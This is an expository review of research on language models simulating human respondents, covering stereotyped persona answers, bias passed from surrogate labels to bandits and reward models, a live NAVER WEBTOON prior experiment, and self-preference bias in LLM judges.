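Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, collected written answers from 3,200 people and had four models answer as members of 16 groups, such as Black women, Millennials or people with impaired vision. On nearly every measure, the models' answers within a group were more alike than people's. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three.

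The comparison by category was slightly uneven, because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models'. But measures based on wording also found less variety in the models' answers. The models date from 2023, though Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect later models to have the same problem, because training on online text rewards a model for producing the most likely answer. They also raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, but the answers became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's.

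Pew's 2026 test found a similar lack of variety, with nearly all the twins giving the same answer to some questions. Smith and colleagues also report, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

Wang, Shan and Ku found the reverse. For pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points, the median model's differences were only about a fifth as large as the real ones, even when the prompt included each person's profile. For example, White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the eleven open models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

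How researchers turn a model's output into answers may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model gives "agree" a 55% probability for Democrats and 45% for Republicans, with "disagree" as the only other answer. Averaging the probabilities produces a difference of 10 points between the parties. If the model always gives the likelier answer, every simulated Democrat agrees, every simulated Republican disagrees, and the difference is 100 points. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged probabilities, whereas Pew collected questionnaire answers from its twins. The questions and most of the models also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

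Preference labels are closer to Pew's procedure, because a surrogate usually has to pick one option. Even if the model's probabilities differ too little between groups, picking one option can turn those small differences into large ones in the labels.

### Stereotypes in place of what people say

To find out whether models repeat stereotypes, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected answers from members of a group and from outsiders imitating a member. They then checked which set the models' answers resembled more.

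The questions were about life in American society, and six measures of similarity for each of the four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The model was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of these comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision, and 16 for a non-binary person. People with impaired vision presumably have opinions on immigration that are not about their eyesight, but when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as such a person, it wrote that its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me".

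A plausible cause is the training data. Authors rarely state their race or disability in their writing, so a phrase such as "a blind person" is often written by someone who isn't blind. Using a typical name instead of a label made the answers for Black men and women more like those of actual group members, though not in every model.

The researchers found no such effect when the models judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote something more positively, because the persona made little difference to their output. Comparing two chatbot answers may be more like judging a message than like describing one's life, so stereotypes could matter less for AI feedback than for simulated surveys. But if the persona hardly changes a surrogate's judgments, the surrogate is applying the same standard to everyone.

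In the newer tests, some models reversed real differences between groups. Roman Catholics in the Pew sample were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. When the prompt included religion, seven of the eleven open models tested by Wang, Shan and Ku made atheists more likely to say this. In the ISSP data, real respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to regard American ancestry as important for being truly American, but six models reversed this difference.

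When the open models showed a clear difference where a real one existed, they got its direction wrong in about one case in nine overall. The share was higher for some traits, at about a quarter for religion and a fifth for age in the Pew survey, and almost half for ethnic origin in the ISSP.

### Why demographic details help on average

Describing people in more detail helps correct a surrogate that gives everyone the same answer. When the prompt included each person's 15-item demographic profile, the median open model reproduced 41.8% of the real differences between groups in the Pew survey, up from 22.6% without the profile.

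To see where the improvement came from, Wang, Shan and Ku gave the models one person's earlier answers together with another person's demographic profile. A model that relied on the earlier answers would still show the differences between the real groups. The median model reproduced 12% of those differences when the researchers grouped the predictions by people's real traits, and 36% when they grouped them by the profile in the prompt. Most of the group differences in the predictions therefore came from the demographic profile.

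Income shows this most clearly. People with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than people earning $30,000–50,000 to own investments such as stocks outside their retirement accounts. In the median model, the difference was 51 points between people *labelled* with these incomes and 2 points between people who really had them.

A label is useful when it largely determines the answer. With the correct profiles, the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in their attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, so the data contained information about attitudes that the models didn't use. For differences between religious groups, the typical model reproduced 63% of their size on questions about circumstances and none on questions about attitudes. Preferences between emails,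 vaccines or chatbot answers seem closer to attitudes than to circumstances.

Adding profiles to a surrogate can improve its average fit while spreading stereotypes. Suppose groups differ by 20 points on each of ten questions, and a surrogate without profiles shows no differences. Its average error is 20 points. With profiles, it shows a 15-point difference on eight questions, an error of 5 points each. On the other two, it shows a 10-point difference in the wrong direction, an error of 30 points each. The average error falls to 10 points, but on those two questions the surrogate now shows the wrong group as more supportive, where before it showed no difference.

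In the experiment, the profile lowered the average error in the Pew group differences for seven of the open models, but five of those seven reversed more differences than before. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average error fell by 1.9 points while the number of reversals rose by 104.

Newer and larger models made fewer of these errors. In each family that Wang, Shan and Ku tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences. The best open and commercial models still reproduced only about 60% of those differences, while the regression reproduced 82%.

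Expanding a synthetic profile from four items to nine, by adding details such as the person's exact age, job and city, made the estimates for the population and its subgroups worse than with no profile at all. Removing traits can also make the results worse. When religion was left out, the median model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%.

These results are a reason for caution about methods like that of Alamdari and colleagues, in which the surrogate plays made-up people. A made-up donor has no real earlier answers, so the surrogate has only the description to work from. When Wang, Shan and Ku removed the earlier answers from their prompts, the models reproduced 40% of the group differences in the Pew survey and 34% in the ISSP, about as many as before, so they had been relying on the labels even when they had the answers.

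### Where simulated people have worked

Language models have done well at some kinds of simulation, especially predicting average effects. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes a test by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 survey experiments. Its estimates of 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were, on average, at least as accurate as human forecasts. Dillion and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between a language model's moral judgements and people's.

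A high correlation doesn't rule out several kinds of error. It would still be 0.85 if every GPT-4 estimate were doubled, and the raw estimates did tend to be too large. The model can also predict an average effect accurately while misrepresenting the groups within it. If a message persuades younger people by 10 points and older people not at all, a surrogate that predicts 5 points for both is wrong about each group, but its average is correct if the groups are the same size.

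This success nevertheless fits the vaccine results, in which much of the bandit's gain probably came from preferences that most people share.

How well a simulation appears to work also depends on how researchers set it up. Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details and the way of presenting the questions. The people had answered questionnaires on whether the world is just and on their gut feelings about Black and White Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26 for the real participants and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations.

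In one case, changing only the temperature shifted GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.24 at a temperature of 1, almost exactly the human figure, to 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. With only 85 people, chance could explain some of these differences. The human figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the human sample in two, one half predicted the other's correlation with a median error of 0.24, barely better than the simulations' 0.26. The wide range of results is still worrying, because simulations at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness, ranged just as widely.

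A set-up that did well on one test often did badly on another. The simulations that were better at ranking people by their belief in a just world were, if anything, slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the two questionnaires. In a second study, Cummins reran a well-known 2023 simulation by Argyle and colleagues with 66 other set-ups. The correlation with human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the set-up.

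If a developer tries many prompts and keeps the one that best matches a human survey, that prompt may work poorly beyond that survey. It could match the overall share of each answer and still get the differences between older and younger people wrong.

### Recommendations from the language model itself

Some studies examine stereotypes in recommendations directly, without a downstream learner. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a list of 500 films, songs or colleges and asked for the best 20 for a user. The prompt mentioned one trait of the user, such as gender or nationality, or none.

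When the prompt mentioned no trait, action films made up 35% of the recommendations from Gemma 3 4B. The share was 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl". The gap was smaller for "a male" (32%) and "a female" (18%).

In another test, 91.3% of the films that the larger Gemma 3 12B recommended to a user with no stated trait were Western. The share was 94% for an American user and 22% for a Japanese user, so the model seems to assume a Western user by default. But it chose from 500 of the highest-rated films on IMDb, a large film website, and many of those were probably Western. If 90% of them were, a random selection would have had nearly the same share as the user with no stated trait. An African user got 96% Western films, which Andre and colleagues regard as an anomaly.

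College recommendations could matter more to a person's life than film recommendations. The researchers compared each user's list with the one for a user with no trait. Based on their figures for Gemma 3 4B, the two lists shared roughly 12 of 20 colleges on average, compared with about 17 of 20 songs. Part of this difference may be useful, since a student in Japan may well want more Japanese universities.

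A model that ignored every trait would get a perfect score in this audit, even if people with different traits wanted different things. The researchers acknowledge this problem. Comparing the 14.8% figure with what girls actually choose could show whether it is too low and by how much, but the audit includes no human choices.

The audit also tested whether telling the model more about a user's taste reduces the influence of demographics. When Andre and colleagues described the user to Gemma 3 12B as an action film fan, the lists for different traits became more alike. This is encouraging, though some of the added similarity is probably just because both lists then fill up with action films.

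A company could use such a model to choose films directly, and users would see its stereotypes straight away. If the model acts as a surrogate instead, a bandit trained on its choices could start out recommending fewer action films to girls. The audit makes this a reasonable concern, but it didn't include a bandit trained on the model's choices.

### Can the learner store the error?

A bandit can repeat an error about older people's preferences only if its features let it treat them differently from other people. Alamdari and colleagues' vaccine bandit can make this distinction because its features multiply personal traits by the differences between vaccines.

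A bandit with a single set of attribute weights for everyone can't learn a separate rule for older people, but the error still affects what it learns. In the table of donors, the stereotype lowers the overall share for the personal email from 65% to 50%. A bandit that can't distinguish older donors from younger ones would therefore estimate that donors have no preference between the two emails, when overall they prefer the personal one.

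Bayley and colleagues describe their features as a person's traits listed alongside the differences between the two options. If the bandit's features did not include products of traits and attributes, it gave each attribute the same weight for everyone and could pass on only errors that remain after averaging over the whole population. Either way, they measured only total regret, not regret for each group.

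A reward model that is given a question and two answers, but nothing about the person asking, has to apply one ranking to everyone. It can then inherit a surrogate's tendency to answer as one group, but it can inherit a stereotype about a group only when the text contains some clue to the person's identity, such as a name or a dialect. Comparing the reward model's scores with the choices of raters from different groups would show which group's preferences they most resemble. To tell whether the resemblance came from the surrogate, one would also need a reward model trained on human labels for the same answers.

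### What happened after training on generated data

The most direct experiments come from a related field in which language models write training examples instead of choosing between options. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 biographies of people in six professions, including nurses, dentists and software engineers. In different runs, they replaced between 5% and 50% of the real biographies with ones Llama had written. Some prompts specified a man or a woman, some gave only a name, and others described two people and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one".

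The trained model then had to identify people's professions from real biographies, half of them about men and half about women. It was more accurate for men and less accurate for women than a model trained only on real biographies, whatever the type and amount of synthetic text. It also suggested higher salaries than before for both sexes, but the increase was usually larger for men.

The biographies contained no salaries, so the model hadn't copied a pay gap from them. When the prompt left gender open, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in most of the professions, including professor and software engineer. Yet this synthetic data produced the largest disparities when the trained model recommended candidates for a job. How often a group appears in synthetic data is therefore a poor predictor of how the learner will treat that group.

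The researchers also repeated the process over several rounds, mixing new real biographies with an equal number of synthetic ones each time. Suggested salaries rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy at identifying professions eventually declined for both.

The direction of the effect sometimes changed with other models. Four Qwen3 models behaved like Llama, with larger salary increases for men. But after training on synthetic biographies, GPT-4o-mini suggested higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and it recommended fewer men for jobs. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also moved in women's favour. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make GPT-4o-mini fairer had left it with a tendency to favour women, which the synthetic data then strengthened. A developer who sees the effect in one model can't assume it will favour the same group in another.

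Their experiments on culture come closer to testing the full chain from surrogate to learner, because they include human answers. The researchers had Llama answer international survey questions as a person influenced by Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. Its answers differed more from people's answers for the Arabic and Chinese cultures than for the Portuguese and Spanish ones. The researchers then mixed these and other synthetic answers with real survey data and trained Llama on the mixture.

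The trained model became worse at recognising bias and insults in texts from all four cultures. When 20% or 50% of the training data was synthetic, it also used more negative adjectives in stories about characters with Arabic names, while its stories about characters with Spanish names became less negative. Smaller shares of synthetic data often improved its detection of spam, vulgar language and hate speech.

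This is good evidence that generated data can change how a model treats different groups, but it's less conclusive about whether learners inherit bias from preference labels. The learner was trained to reproduce text, and Li, Chen and colleagues leave training on preferences to future work. Llama both generated the data and learned from it, so the experiments with it don't test whether one model's errors pass to another. The salary and hiring tests had no human preferences for comparison, and measured how far the model moved from equal treatment. That is a reasonable standard for salaries, but it wouldn't be for films or emails, where groups may want different things.

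## How can lower regret or higher accuracy hide the bias?

Li, Chen and colleagues counted Llama's mistakes for women and men separately, so they could see that it had become less accurate for women. Most studies of learners trained on a surrogate's labels instead report one overall figure, such as a bandit's regret or a reward model's accuracy. That figure can improve even when the learner has inherited a serious bias.

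### Averages over different people

Suppose 90% of a bandit's users belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the bandit picks one of two options for each user. With a cold start, it picks the wrong one half the time for both groups. Pre-training on a surrogate's labels lowers the error rate to 30% for A but raises it to 60% for B. Over 1,000 choices, the bandit makes this many mistakes:

| | Cold start | Pre-trained | Change |
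|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (900 choices) | 450 | 270 | −40% |
| Group B (100 choices) | 50 | 60 | +20% |
| Everyone | 500 | 330 | −34% |

A developer who looks only at the bottom row sees regret fall by a third and has no reason to suspect that pre-training made things worse for group B. Even if the pre-trained bandit were wrong every time for B, it would make 370 mistakes in total, 26% fewer than the cold start. Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the harm to B, because a narrower confidence interval only makes the average more certain.

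Higher accuracy can also hide the bias. Suppose group A makes 90% of the choices and group B makes 10%, and a reward model correctly predicts 70% of each group's choices. A new model trained on a surrogate's labels correctly predicts 76% of A's choices and 60% of B's. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 74.4%, even though the new model is less accurate for B.

Training can also average over people before anyone measures the result. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a language model tuned to average preferences may serve some groups badly. It cites a proof that pooling everyone's labels amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count when preferences depend on something the model can't see, such as who is asking. The Borda count ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them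 Y, Z, X. Most people prefer X to Y, but X wins 60% of its comparisons and Y wins 70%, because everybody prefers Y to Z. The pooled labels therefore put Y first. This happens even when the human labels are perfectly accurate, and a surrogate's errors about either group are an additional source of bias.

A small group also supplies less of the data a bandit needs to serve it well. In simulations for *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), a bandit chose between classifiers used on two groups. Its regret over 50,000 rounds generally rose as the smaller group's share fell from 50% to 1%. The bandit had no prior from a language model, so a bad prior would be a further disadvantage.

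### Has anyone measured regret by group?

No published study seems to report regret by group for a bandit pre-trained on simulated choices. Alamdari and colleagues left subgroups to later research, and Bayley and colleagues reported regret only for all respondents together.

Such a study would need no new surveys or labels. All three conjoint surveys that Bayley and colleagues used recorded respondents' demographics, including age, gender, income and ideology. A researcher could rerun the bandits with and without pre-training and add up the mistakes separately for older and younger respondents.

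The main difficulty is sample size. A group that makes up 10% of respondents supplies about 100 of the first 1,000 choices. With 100 choices, the difference between the two bandits' error rates has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, more than the 10-point harm to group B in the example. Using all 9,855 choices in the vaccine survey would reduce the margin to about 4 points, but a warm start matters most in the early choices. Running the experiment many times with the respondents in a different order each time would help, because different members of the group would then come early.

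### A live test at NAVER WEBTOON

The closest evidence comes from a test with real readers in which a language model scored the options. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, describe a new feature on NAVER WEBTOON, a Korean online comics platform with about 4,000 active titles. The feature shows people other readers' comments on comics they might like. A separate system first picks 50 comics for each person, and a bandit then chooses ten comments about those comics.

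The bandit uses *Thompson sampling*. For each comment, it keeps a probability distribution over possible click rates, based on the data so far. Each time someone opens the page, it draws one click rate at random from each comment's distribution and shows the ten comments with the highest draws. A comment with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and a chance to collect clicks. Thompson sampling explores through these random draws, while LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty.

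The distribution for each comment is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). Every click adds 1 to α, and every time the comment appears without a click adds 1 to β. The starting values are the *prior*. In the control condition both started at 1, which makes every click rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. In the other two conditions, GPT-4.1 estimated a click rate μ for each comment, and the bandit started with

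α = 1 + 40μ and β = 1 + 40(1 − μ)

rounded to whole numbers. An estimate of 0.2 therefore had the same effect as 40 real appearances with 8 clicks.

GPT-4.1 first gave each comment a base score for general appeal. For the gender-based prior, it also estimated how far to adjust that score for men and for women, and the bandit added twice the adjustment to the base score. If a comment had a base score of 0.2 and adjustments of +0.1 for men and −0.05 for women, the bandit would start with 16 imaginary clicks out of 40 for male readers and 4 out of 40 for female readers. Lee and Kang describe the demographic information as a weak signal, but in this example it makes the starting estimate four times as high for men as for women.

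The content-based prior ignored gender. GPT-4.1 read all the eligible comments on a comic, identified five themes that readers liked, and gave a bonus to comments that expressed them well. In every condition, the bandit kept separate counts for eight groups of readers, defined by gender and four age bands.

For four weeks in March and April 2026, the platform compared the three priors on randomly assigned users, about 595,000 for each prior:

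| | Control | Gender-based prior | Content-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments clicked | 1.82% | 1.85% | 1.72% |
| Change from control | | +1.5% | −5.7% |
| Clicks followed by reading | 41.1% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Change from control | | +1.2% | +1.4% |

Only the 5.7% fall in clicks is statistically significant. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the gender-based prior made little difference, since the 95% interval for its effect on clicks runs from −0.5% to +3.6%.

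The gender-based prior raised clicks by 1.5% overall, but its effect differed considerably between groups. Clicks rose by 13.8% (interval 7.2% to 20.6%) among males aged 17 or under, while the prior had no detectable effect in any of the four female groups, where estimates ranged from −5.2% to +0.8%. The content-based prior significantly reduced clicks among women aged 18–27 and 28–37, by 5.6% to 9.3%.

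One possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 judges boys' tastes better than women's, but the test doesn't establish this. Lee and Kang checked its scores against clicks in the control condition, where the scores had not influenced which comments appeared. Comments that scored higher for female readers tended to get more clicks, as did comments that scored higher for male readers. The groups may also respond differently because they see different comics. The comic a comment was about explained between 22% and 51% of the variation in click rates, depending on the minimum number of appearances required to include a comment.

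Lee and Kang make 32 comparisons by group (eight groups, two priors and two outcomes) and mention no correction for making so many. If neither prior had any effect, one or two of the 32 would probably still look significant at the usual 5% level. The result for teenage boys would stay significant even after a strict correction, but some of the weaker ones might not.

Staff had also screened the comments by hand, so even the control condition chose from good comments. Without screening, the priors might have made a bigger difference. GPT-4.1, no longer a leading model by then, scored comments instead of choosing between them as a simulated reader. The test is therefore indirect evidence about bandits trained on preference labels, but it shows that a language model's prior can help one group a lot without detectably helping others.

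The results also average over comments at different stages. Among comments that had already appeared 10–49 times, the gender-based prior raised clicks by 9.5% and the content-based prior raised them by 7.8%. Among comments with at least 200 earlier appearances, the content-based prior lowered clicks by 4.2%. This comparison is less reliable than the one between groups of readers, because the platform assigned readers to the priors at random, whereas the priors themselves influence which comments reach 10 or 200 appearances.

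### Doing better than a random guess

The main results compare the vaccine bandits with a cold start, which begins by guessing. A surrogate can make very large mistakes and still help a bandit beat a random guess.

In the earlier example, people give a vaccine's efficacy a weight of 0.3 and its duration a weight of 0.2. One can draw these weights as an arrow that goes 0.3 units to the right and 0.2 units up, and draw a surrogate's weights the same way. If the differences between vaccines on the two attributes are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the share of pairs that the surrogate ranks differently from people is the angle between the two arrows divided by 180°.

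A surrogate that ignores duration has an arrow pointing straight to the right. Its angle is 34°, so it ranks 81% of pairs the way people do. A surrogate with weights of 0.3 and −0.2 has the wrong sign on duration, so it favors vaccines that wear off sooner. Its angle is 67°, but it still ranks 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A bandit trained on its labels could easily have lower regret at first than one that starts by guessing, even though it has learned the opposite of people's preference about duration.

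As Alamdari and colleagues argued, simulated labels that only beat random guessing can still be worth using, so their usefulness doesn't show how close they are to human preferences.

Measuring how closely the surrogate matches real people requires stronger comparisons. One option is a bandit that starts with some common knowledge, such as a preference for effective vaccines, applied equally to everyone. If simulated people give no better start than this, the surrogate has added no information about how people differ. A second option is to pre-train a bandit on real answers from other respondents, which would show how much of the possible improvement the simulated answers achieve. If simulated answers lowered regret by 20%, the surrogate would be a good substitute for people if real answers lowered it by 22%, but a poor one if they lowered it by 50%.

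NAVER WEBTOON's control was a weak baseline too. Because the comic explains so much of the variation in clicks, a prior that gave each comment its comic's average click rate might have done well without any language model. Lee and Kang found that the gender-based prior raised clicks by 2.7% for unpopular comics and 0.8% for popular ones. They suggest that a comment adds less when the comic is already attractive.

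A reward model's accuracy is usually compared with 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss between two answers. But if people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a program that always picks the longer answer scores 60%. A reward model with 65% accuracy on those pairs may have learned little beyond a preference for longer answers.

### Clicks are not the same as reading

Regret is lost reward, so it depends on what the developer counts as reward. The NAVER WEBTOON bandit learned only from clicks, but the platform presumably wants people to find comics they enjoy. With the content-based prior, clicks fell by 5.7%, while the share of clicks followed by reading rose by 1.4%, though the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

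Lee and Kang attribute both changes to one process. A comment about what makes a comic distinctive attracts fewer people, but those who click are more likely to enjoy that kind of comic. If so, judging a bandit by clicks alone would understate its performance.

However, the share of clicks that lead to reading can rise because there are fewer clicks. Multiplying that share by the click rate gives the number of times a comment led someone to read, which was about 75 per 10,000 comments shown in the control condition, 77 with the gender-based prior and 71 with the content-based prior. So the content-based prior led to about 4% less reading per comment shown than the control condition, despite more reading per click. Among women aged 28–37, reading per click rose significantly, by 6.4%, but they also clicked less, so reading per comment shown was somewhere between 3.5% lower and 0.5% higher.

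A proxy can also make a biased surrogate look right. Suppose a surrogate ranks dramatic fundraising emails above plain ones. Donors open 30% of the dramatic emails and give money after 5% of those opens, which makes 15 donations per 1,000 emails. They open 20% of the plain emails and give money after 9% of those opens, which makes 18. If the bandit's reward is an opened email, real donors' behaviour matches the surrogate's ranking. A bandit that sends the dramatic emails has no regret by that measure, but the charity gets three fewer donations per 1,000 emails than it would from the plain ones. More data on which emails real donors open won't correct the bias, because it doesn't measure donations.

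Click rate also doesn't measure variety. Both of GPT-4.1's priors led the bandit to show fewer different comments per comic and to give the most frequent comment a larger share of appearances. Repetition could make the feature less appealing over time, but a four-week click rate might not reflect that.

The vaccine survey also measured a proxy, choices between hypothetical vaccines, so a bandit that predicts those choices well may still predict poorly which vaccine a person would actually take.

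### Judges that are related to the surrogate

In the fundraising experiment, GPT-4o stood in for the donors, so it graded a bandit trained on its own labels. Similarly, developers often train a language model on one company's data and then evaluate it with a model from the same company. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this inflates the results. The title refers to a judge's tendency to favour a model that learned from a model related to the judge.

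GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a small model, called a *student*, was then trained to imitate each set of answers. Two students at a time answered questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, two standard chatbot tests, and the original three models judged which student's answer was better.

In one of these contests, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge but only 36.8% when Gemini was. Both judges saw the same answers, so the difference must come from the judges. To turn it into a score, Li, Sun and colleagues take the average of the two win rates, 45.95%, and calculate how far GPT-4o's figure is above it:

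(55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%

The same calculation for Gemini and its own student gives 16.9%. The *preference leakage score* is the average of the two results, 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap in percentage points between the judges, which is 18.3 here.

Over both tests, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with students based on Mistral 7B and 27.9% with students based on Qwen 2.5 14B. It was also high for Llama and Gemini, at 16.4% and 21.9%. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1% and 1.7%), so judges don't always favour their own students.

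The score also depended on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. The figures below are for Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One model learned from the other's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

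In the second row, a student that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the answers used to train a new student, and the judges still favoured new students whose training traced back to them. This matters because developers rarely disclose all the sources of their training data, and a judge from a different company may still be related to a student if both learned from the same model's outputs.

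These students learned by imitating whole answers, whereas a surrogate in AI feedback only chooses between answers. Li, Sun and colleagues also tested this case by training students first on answers written by people, then with DPO on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of existing answers. The score was only 5.2%. By comparison, rewording the judges' instructions raised one score in the main experiment from 28.7% to 38.7%. So preference labels seem to cause much less leakage than imitation, at least with DPO. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, which can amplify small biases.

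A judge may favour its own student because the student really is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Surface* that when models judge their own answers, a higher score can also reflect quality instead of bias, so researchers need an independent standard. The preference leakage score shows that two judges disagree about the same answers, but not which of them is mistaken.

For an independent standard, Li, Sun and colleagues had three people compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions, and took the majority choice for each. The first version of the paper gives the figures:

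| Share of wins for the first student | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's student against Gemini's | 53% | 58% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-4o's student against Llama's | 62% | 68% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama's student against Gemini's | 36% | 46% | 17% | 39% |

Gemini clearly favoured its own student. It gave that student 60% of the wins against GPT-4o's student and 83% against Llama's, while people gave it 47% and 64%. GPT-4o favoured its own student by only 5 or 6 percentage points more than people did, which could be chance with 100 questions. Llama showed no consistent preference for its own.

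An unrelated judge can also be far from human opinion. When GPT-4o's student was compared with Llama's, Gemini was related to neither, but its verdicts were further from people's than those of the other two judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that judges from different companies make correlated errors, which is another reason not to treat an unrelated model as a substitute for people.

The judges don't seem to favour their students by recognising them. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as chance. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers do carry traces of their source. Style is probably part of the explanation. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini,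 but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

Explicitly warning GPT-4 against self-preference when it acted as a judge did not reduce its bias. On pairs that people had already labelled, its mistakes favoured the related model by 17.8 percentage points without the warning and 18.3 with it.

A related judge's scores still have some value. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that search and text-generation systems built with a language-model judge improve, and that the improvement remains when people assess the results. The problem arises when the same judge also ranks the systems. In the sample of 100 questions, GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed that GPT-4o's student was better than Gemini's, but its lead was 17 points when GPT-4o judged and 6 points when the annotators did.

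## Does later human feedback remove the bias?

A judge that shares a learner's bias can't expose it, but a bandit in use also gets answers from real people, and each answer moves its estimates towards their preferences. How far they move depends on how much the surrogate's labels count. If those labels count as κ observations and the bandit has since made n real ones, the surrogate's share of the estimate is

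κ / (κ + n)

and the same fraction of its systematic error remains. If the surrogate put an email's response rate 10 points too high, the estimate is still 5 points too high when n reaches κ.

In the webtoon test, Lee, Kang and colleagues set κ to 40 so that the priors had a visible effect. A typical comment appeared 12 times in a week, so GPT-4.1's guess still made up 40/52, or 77%, of its estimated click rate. Only about a quarter of comments appeared at least 40 times, enough to reduce that share to half or less.

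Waiting longer didn't reduce GPT-4.1's share, because the bandit used only the last seven days of clicks. If it had kept all its data, a comment with 12 appearances a week would have had 120 after ten weeks, and the share would have fallen to 25%. With the seven-day window, it stayed at 77%. The bandit also kept separate counts for eight groups of readers. If the 12 appearances are a total for all eight, a typical group supplied one or two of them, and GPT-4.1's share within that group was about 96%.

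Pre-training can count for much more than 40 observations. In the fundraising test, Alamdari and colleagues pre-trained the bandit on 20 synthetic records for each of 1,000 donors and then ran it for 1,000 steps, so about 95% of its evidence at the end was synthetic. If a bandit were given 10,000 synthetic vaccine choices at full weight and then all 9,855 real ones from the survey, about half of its evidence would be synthetic.

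These shares apply only if the synthetic and real data cover the same kinds of people and options in the same proportions. Correcting a mistaken belief about one religious group requires answers from that group. Suppose a program assigns synthetic people one of six religions with equal probability, but one of those religions accounts for only 2% of real people. That religion gets about 1,670 of the 10,000 synthetic choices and 197 of the 9,855 real ones. After the whole survey, the bandit's data on this group is still 89% synthetic.

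### Why a shrinking gain doesn't mean a shrinking bias

The benefit of pre-training did fade in the vaccine test. With GPT-3.5's labels, Alamdari and colleagues measured these reductions in total regret compared with a cold start:

| Real choices so far | Reduction in total regret | Synthetic share of the evidence, if 10,000 synthetic choices count fully |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.2% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 14.9% | 83% |
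| 9,855 | 8.1% | 50% |

They explain the decline by saying that the cold-started bandit catches up once it has enough real data. But it can catch up by correcting its own early mistakes while the pre-trained bandit keeps the ones it inherited.

The percentages also fall for an arithmetical reason. Total regret includes every mistake since the start, so an early lead becomes a smaller share of it over time. If the cold-started bandit made 400 mistakes in every 1,000 choices, pre-training would have saved 77 mistakes by the first row of the table, 119 by the second and 318 by the third. A real bandit improves, so the later savings were probably smaller. Pre-training would have saved nothing more after the first row only if the cold-started bandit's total regret grew less than 2.4-fold while the number of choices grew almost tenfold. Pre-training was therefore probably still affecting the bandit's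 picks well after the first 1,000 choices. LinUCB cannot keep the useful part of that influence and drop the rest.

When the surrogate ignores how long a vaccine's protection lasts, a bandit pre-trained on 10,000 of its synthetic choices starts with a weight of zero on duration. People give duration a weight of 0.2. The bandit's weight rises to only 0.02 after 1,000 real choices, 0.03 after 2,000 and 0.10 after 9,855. Over that period, the share of vaccine pairs it ranks wrongly falls from 19% to 9%. A cold-started bandit with only efficacy and duration to learn would rank about 99% of pairs correctly after 1,000 choices. The actual vaccine bandit had many more weights to learn, so pre-training stayed useful for longer, but the inherited error fades at the same slow rate in both cases.

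Bayley and colleagues warn that a bandit would act on a surrogate's demographic biases as soon as it went into use, before human feedback could correct them, and that such biases "can persist downstream". They didn't measure how long the biases last, which would require tracking the individual weights, or the mistakes for each group, as the real choices came in.

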